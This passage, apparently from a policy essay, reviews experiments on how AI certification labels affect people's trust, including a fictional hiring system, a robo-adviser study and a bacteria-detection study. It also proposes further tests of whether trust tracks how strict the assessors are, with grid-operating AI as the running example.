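These effects are small to medium, between 0.27 and 0.51 standard deviations, and the design may well have inflated them. All participants rated the same systems before and after reading an explanation of the label, and there was no comparison group. After reading the explanation, participants could have guessed what the researchers expected. The foundation that owns the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the survey but had no part in the research.

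When asked who should award a certification label, 86 per cent of respondents named the government or a non-governmental organisation, and only 5 per cent named a company. Only 55 per cent agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. The interviews suggest this was partly because the label gave no information about how often the AI was right. One interviewee wanted to know whether a system was correct 99 per cent of the time or 80 per cent. Some worried that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust".

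### Three experiments with an invented label

A better design shows the label to some people and not to others, as *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) did in three experiments. Participants in the first two were volunteers recruited through social media, mostly people in their twenties living in Germany. They imagined applying to a company that used a fictional AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview.

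The researchers measured two kinds of trust on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust is the belief that a system is competent and reliable. Affective trust is the belief that it means well, which they measured with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being." Participants also rated how likely they were to use such systems.

The third experiment had 846 participants, recruited to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Half considered high-stakes systems, for job and university applications, and half considered systems that recommend music or television series. The table shows how much higher the ratings were with a label than without one.

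| Experiment | Label | Affective trust | Cognitive trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (128 people) | Simple | +0.84 | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| Second (232 people) | Simple | +1.53 | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| Second | Detailed | +1.97 | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| UK, low stakes | Detailed | +0.99 | +0.77 | +0.55 |
| UK, high stakes | Detailed | +0.87 | +0.81 | +0.72 |

The first two experiments used the same simple label, the same fictional system and similar volunteers, yet the effect was about twice as large in the second, so neither figure is very reliable. The UK results are more dependable. With high and low stakes combined, the label raised affective trust by about 0.8 standard deviations, cognitive trust by 0.7 and intention to use by 0.4.

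The stakes made no clear difference to these effects, even though participants saw the hiring and university decisions as more consequential. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people use a label as a shortcut and assume the certifier has already allowed for the higher risk. A real certifier may not have done so. The Swiss survey found larger effects when the stakes were high, but its participants chose their own scenarios.

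The detailed label listed an EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In the second experiment, it raised cognitive trust by about half a point more than the simple label did. Participants learned nothing about how well MyJob met any of the requirements, so a certifier could probably get the same increase by printing a longer list.

In the UK, the label raised affective trust at least as much as it raised belief in the system's competence, even though no assessor of hiring software certifies that the software cares about applicants. People seem to infer much more from a label than it covers.

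In the UK experiment, participants who saw no label read that the system "has not received a certification label", a statement that rarely appears on real products. This statement may have put people off the uncertified system, which would account for part of the gap between the groups. A label might therefore have less effect if the alternative were no mention of certification.

### What a label does to its competitors

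The UK participants also rated a second system, which had no label. Those who had seen a certified system gave it lower scores, by 0.30 points for cognitive trust and 0.29 for intention to use. Affective trust was 0.13 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

Whether this reaction is reasonable depends on how many developers have applied for certification. Suppose 800 of 1,000 grid products are safe, and the strict assessor from the earlier example passes 95 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. If every developer applies, only 20 per cent of the uncertified products are safe, and people should be very wary of them. If a random tenth apply, about 79 per cent of the uncertified products are safe, close to the 80 per cent among all products.

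A new certification scheme will look more like the second case. So few people are qualified to assess grid AI that most products without a label will be waiting for an assessor, and those that wait longest will lose trust even if nothing is wrong with them. If the first certifiers are lenient, a safe product could even lose trust because an unsafe competitor got its label first.

Scharowski and colleagues point out that a missing label can mean either that a product failed or that nobody has examined it. A public register with separate entries for "refused" and "not yet assessed" would solve most of this problem if people looked at it.

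### When labels made no difference

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it to hand over to a financial adviser. The four versions of the adviser were an AI presented without information about its quality, an AI with a certificate from TÜV AI.Lab (part of a well-known German inspection group), an AI with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, and a certified human.

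| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, proven correct | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof had a statistically significant effect on trust in the AI or on the sum invested. The evidence on trust is fairly strong, since a rough calculation from the averages suggests that the certificate is unlikely to have raised it by more than about 0.1 points, far less than the labels in the UK experiment did. The evidence on money is much weaker because the sums varied widely. By the same calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about €5,000 to a rise of €10,000.

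The median is higher for the proven adviser, which Tausch and colleagues see as a hint of an effect. The averages differ by much less, however, and many participants chose round numbers such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices can move the median a long way.

The certificate's wording may explain part of the result. Participants read that it covered standards and work processes but did not ensure that the adviser functioned correctly, so anyone who took this seriously had little reason to invest more. If that is what happened, the experiment is encouraging for honest labels, because people didn't treat a process certificate as a guarantee of the product. But careful reading can't be the whole explanation, because the proven adviser came with a promise that it would function correctly and drew no more investment. Some participants may have ignored the information or not understood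 what a mathematical proof could show, and they were investing imaginary money.

The only clear effect was on how well participants thought they understood the adviser. On average, they rated their understanding 2.95 out of 5 with no information and 3.30 with the proof, although hardly any of them could have checked a proof.

An earlier preregistered study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. This fits the Swiss preference for public bodies. It also fits *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025), which drew on interviews with 16 practitioners and identified the credibility of the labelling body as one of the main influences on trust. Judging a certificate by the institution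 behind it would be sensible if people knew which institutions deserved their trust, but a well-known name is not a reliable guide, since the assessor at Brumadinho had one too.

Another proposed explanation is a "tipping point" of trust, above which a label adds nothing. This could explain why the Swiss label did more for high-stakes systems, which people trusted less to begin with. It doesn't fit the robo-adviser experiment very well, because average trust there was near the middle of the scale and had room to rise.

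### Misread and counterfeit marks

People misread online seals long before AI certification. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which WebTrust, a seal meant to vouch for an online shop's business and security practices, also raised customers' expectations of the products on sale. Later studies found that users commonly relied too much on web seals and misinterpreted them. If such expectations go unmet, people may become sceptical of seals in general. Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) investigate this problem in *Why So Skeptical?*

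Scharowski and colleagues mention that some products carry the CE marking without meeting EU standards. This misuse helped prompt additional quality labels, which confused consumers further.

The label experiments suggest that a false mark might raise trust, though they didn't test whether people can recognise one. De Almeida and colleagues invented a label and told participants that an unnamed foundation had awarded it after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from an EU expert group. Participants' trust rose even though they had no way to verify this. The robo-adviser's certificate was also fictional, because TÜV AI.Lab was not yet certifying AI systems. A dishonest company could quickly design an equally convincing label.

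A direct test would show people a mixture of genuine and counterfeit marks, each with a link to the certifier's register, and count how many follow the link before deciding whether to trust the mark. Probably very few would, but for infrastructure that might be enough. If one person in 10,000 checked the grid model's mark, that would be 200 people, any of whom could alert a journalist or the regulator. But they would need a public register, which the EU rules don't guarantee for grid systems.

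### After a certified system fails

In the second half of the robo-adviser experiment, participants learned that their money had either gained 10 per cent a year or lost 3 per cent a year over five imaginary years, with half in each group. Trust differed between the groups by 1.25 standard deviations, so the outcome affected trust far more than any certificate did. The researchers had told participants that market conditions were partly responsible for the results.

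Tausch and colleagues expected certified and proven advisers to lose more trust after a failure, because people would feel let down. The results don't clearly support this. The fall in trust seemed to vary between advisers, but no two of them differed reliably, and the human adviser may have lost the most trust.

*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, offers some contrary evidence from a study in which 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they used it, a certificate raised average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. After they used it, the system's reliability mattered most. An unreliable system disappointed participants more if it had a certificate, and this disappointment reduced their trust. However, the certificate also helped users of unreliable systems accept the AI's advice when it was correct.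 The summary gives no figures for these last two effects, so they still need to be confirmed.

Losing trust after a failure can be rational. Suppose a safe grid model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a blackout in any year, an unsafe one has a 5 per cent chance, and people start out 80 per cent sure that theirs is safe. After a blackout caused by the model, they should be only 44 per cent sure. After a year without one, they should be 81 per cent sure.

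The robo-adviser's clients came to trust it much more after good results that were partly luck. If people who rely on the grid respond the same way, a few mild winters could make them much too confident in a bad model, and a blackout caused by a fallen power line could turn them against a good one. An operator that promptly publishes the causes of blackouts would at least help people blame the right thing.

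### Testing whether trust follows safety

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Scharowski, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, presents labels as a way to increase warranted trust, meaning trust that would fall if the system were worse. The label experiments don't establish that labels have this effect. MyJob is fictional, so it has no failure rate, and no assessor could have refused it a certificate. Participants also saw no performance data. The experiments measured how people respond to a label, and whether that response leads them to trust safer systems depends on which systems get the label.

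Let b be the rise in trust when people see a label, s the share of safe systems that pass the assessment, and q the share of unsafe systems that pass. If people respond only to the label, the average difference in trust between safe and unsafe systems is

b × (s − q)

In the UK experiment, the label raised cognitive trust by about 0.79 points (b). The strict assessor passes 95 per cent of safe systems (s) and 20 per cent of unsafe ones (q), so people would trust safe systems more than unsafe ones by an average of 0.59 points. With the lenient assessor, who passes 80 per cent of unsafe systems, the difference would be 0.12 points. If safe and unsafe systems passed equally often, the difference would be zero, although the label would still raise trust by 0.79 points wherever it appeared.

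People who believe every label can end up trusting mostly the right systems, as long as assessors are strict. The danger is that assessors become more lenient and people trust the labels as much as before. A useful experiment would test whether people's trust falls when assessors lower their standards.

Participants could run a small simulated grid for real money. In each round, they would either follow an AI model's forecast or pay for a fixed amount of extra reserve. The researchers would vary three things independently:

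- The model would be reliable or unreliable.
- The assessor would be strict or lenient, and participants would see its record, such as how many deliberately faulty models it had caught.
- The model would have the assessor's label, or participants would learn that the assessor had refused it.

Because the three factors vary independently, some participants would get an unreliable model with a label from a strict assessor. This combination is rare in practice but possible, so the researchers wouldn't have to lie about the assessor.

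Before the first round, participants would say how much they wanted to stake on the model. They would know nothing about its performance, so a careful participant would rely on the assessor's record. With the strict assessor from the earlier example, a labelled model is 75 percentage points more likely to be safe than a refused one. With the lenient assessor, the gap is 33 points.

The label should therefore change the stakes much more when the assessor is strict. If it changes them equally whether the assessor is strict or lenient, people are responding to the badge, and they would probably not notice if a real certifier lowered its standards. Detecting a 0.4-point difference between the two label effects would require about 1,100 participants, if answers vary as much as they did in the UK experiment.

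Participants would then play 20 rounds and choose their stakes again, which would show how quickly experience corrects for a misleading label. The bacteria study already varied reliability and certification separately, and apparently found that participants soon relied more on their experience than on the certification. But they could watch the system make mistakes. People on the grid may see only one serious mistake in ten years, so the assessor's strictness matters far more for them.

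### People who cannot opt out

The Swiss, UK and robo-adviser experiments did not cover power, water or any other service that people can't refuse. Hiring software comes closest, because the employer chooses it, but an applicant can still apply elsewhere. Someone who answers that they are very unlikely to use the grid model will still use it whenever they turn on the oven.

It would make more sense to ask people about decisions they face, such as whether they would support letting the model start power stations without an engineer's approval, or pay £3 a year for extra reserve. A household that depends on medical equipment could say whether it would still keep a backup battery if the model had a certificate. If such a household gave up its battery because of a lenient assessor's label, the label would have done harm, even if it improved the household's opinion of AI.

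The control-room engineers' trust matters most from day to day, because they use the model and can overrule it. If certification makes them less vigilant, as it seems to have done with the users in the bacteria study, they may miss a bad forecast they would otherwise have caught. The operator could measure this in a training simulator by telling some engineers that the model is certified and others that it is awaiting assessment. It could then insert a few badly wrong forecasts and count how many each group catches.
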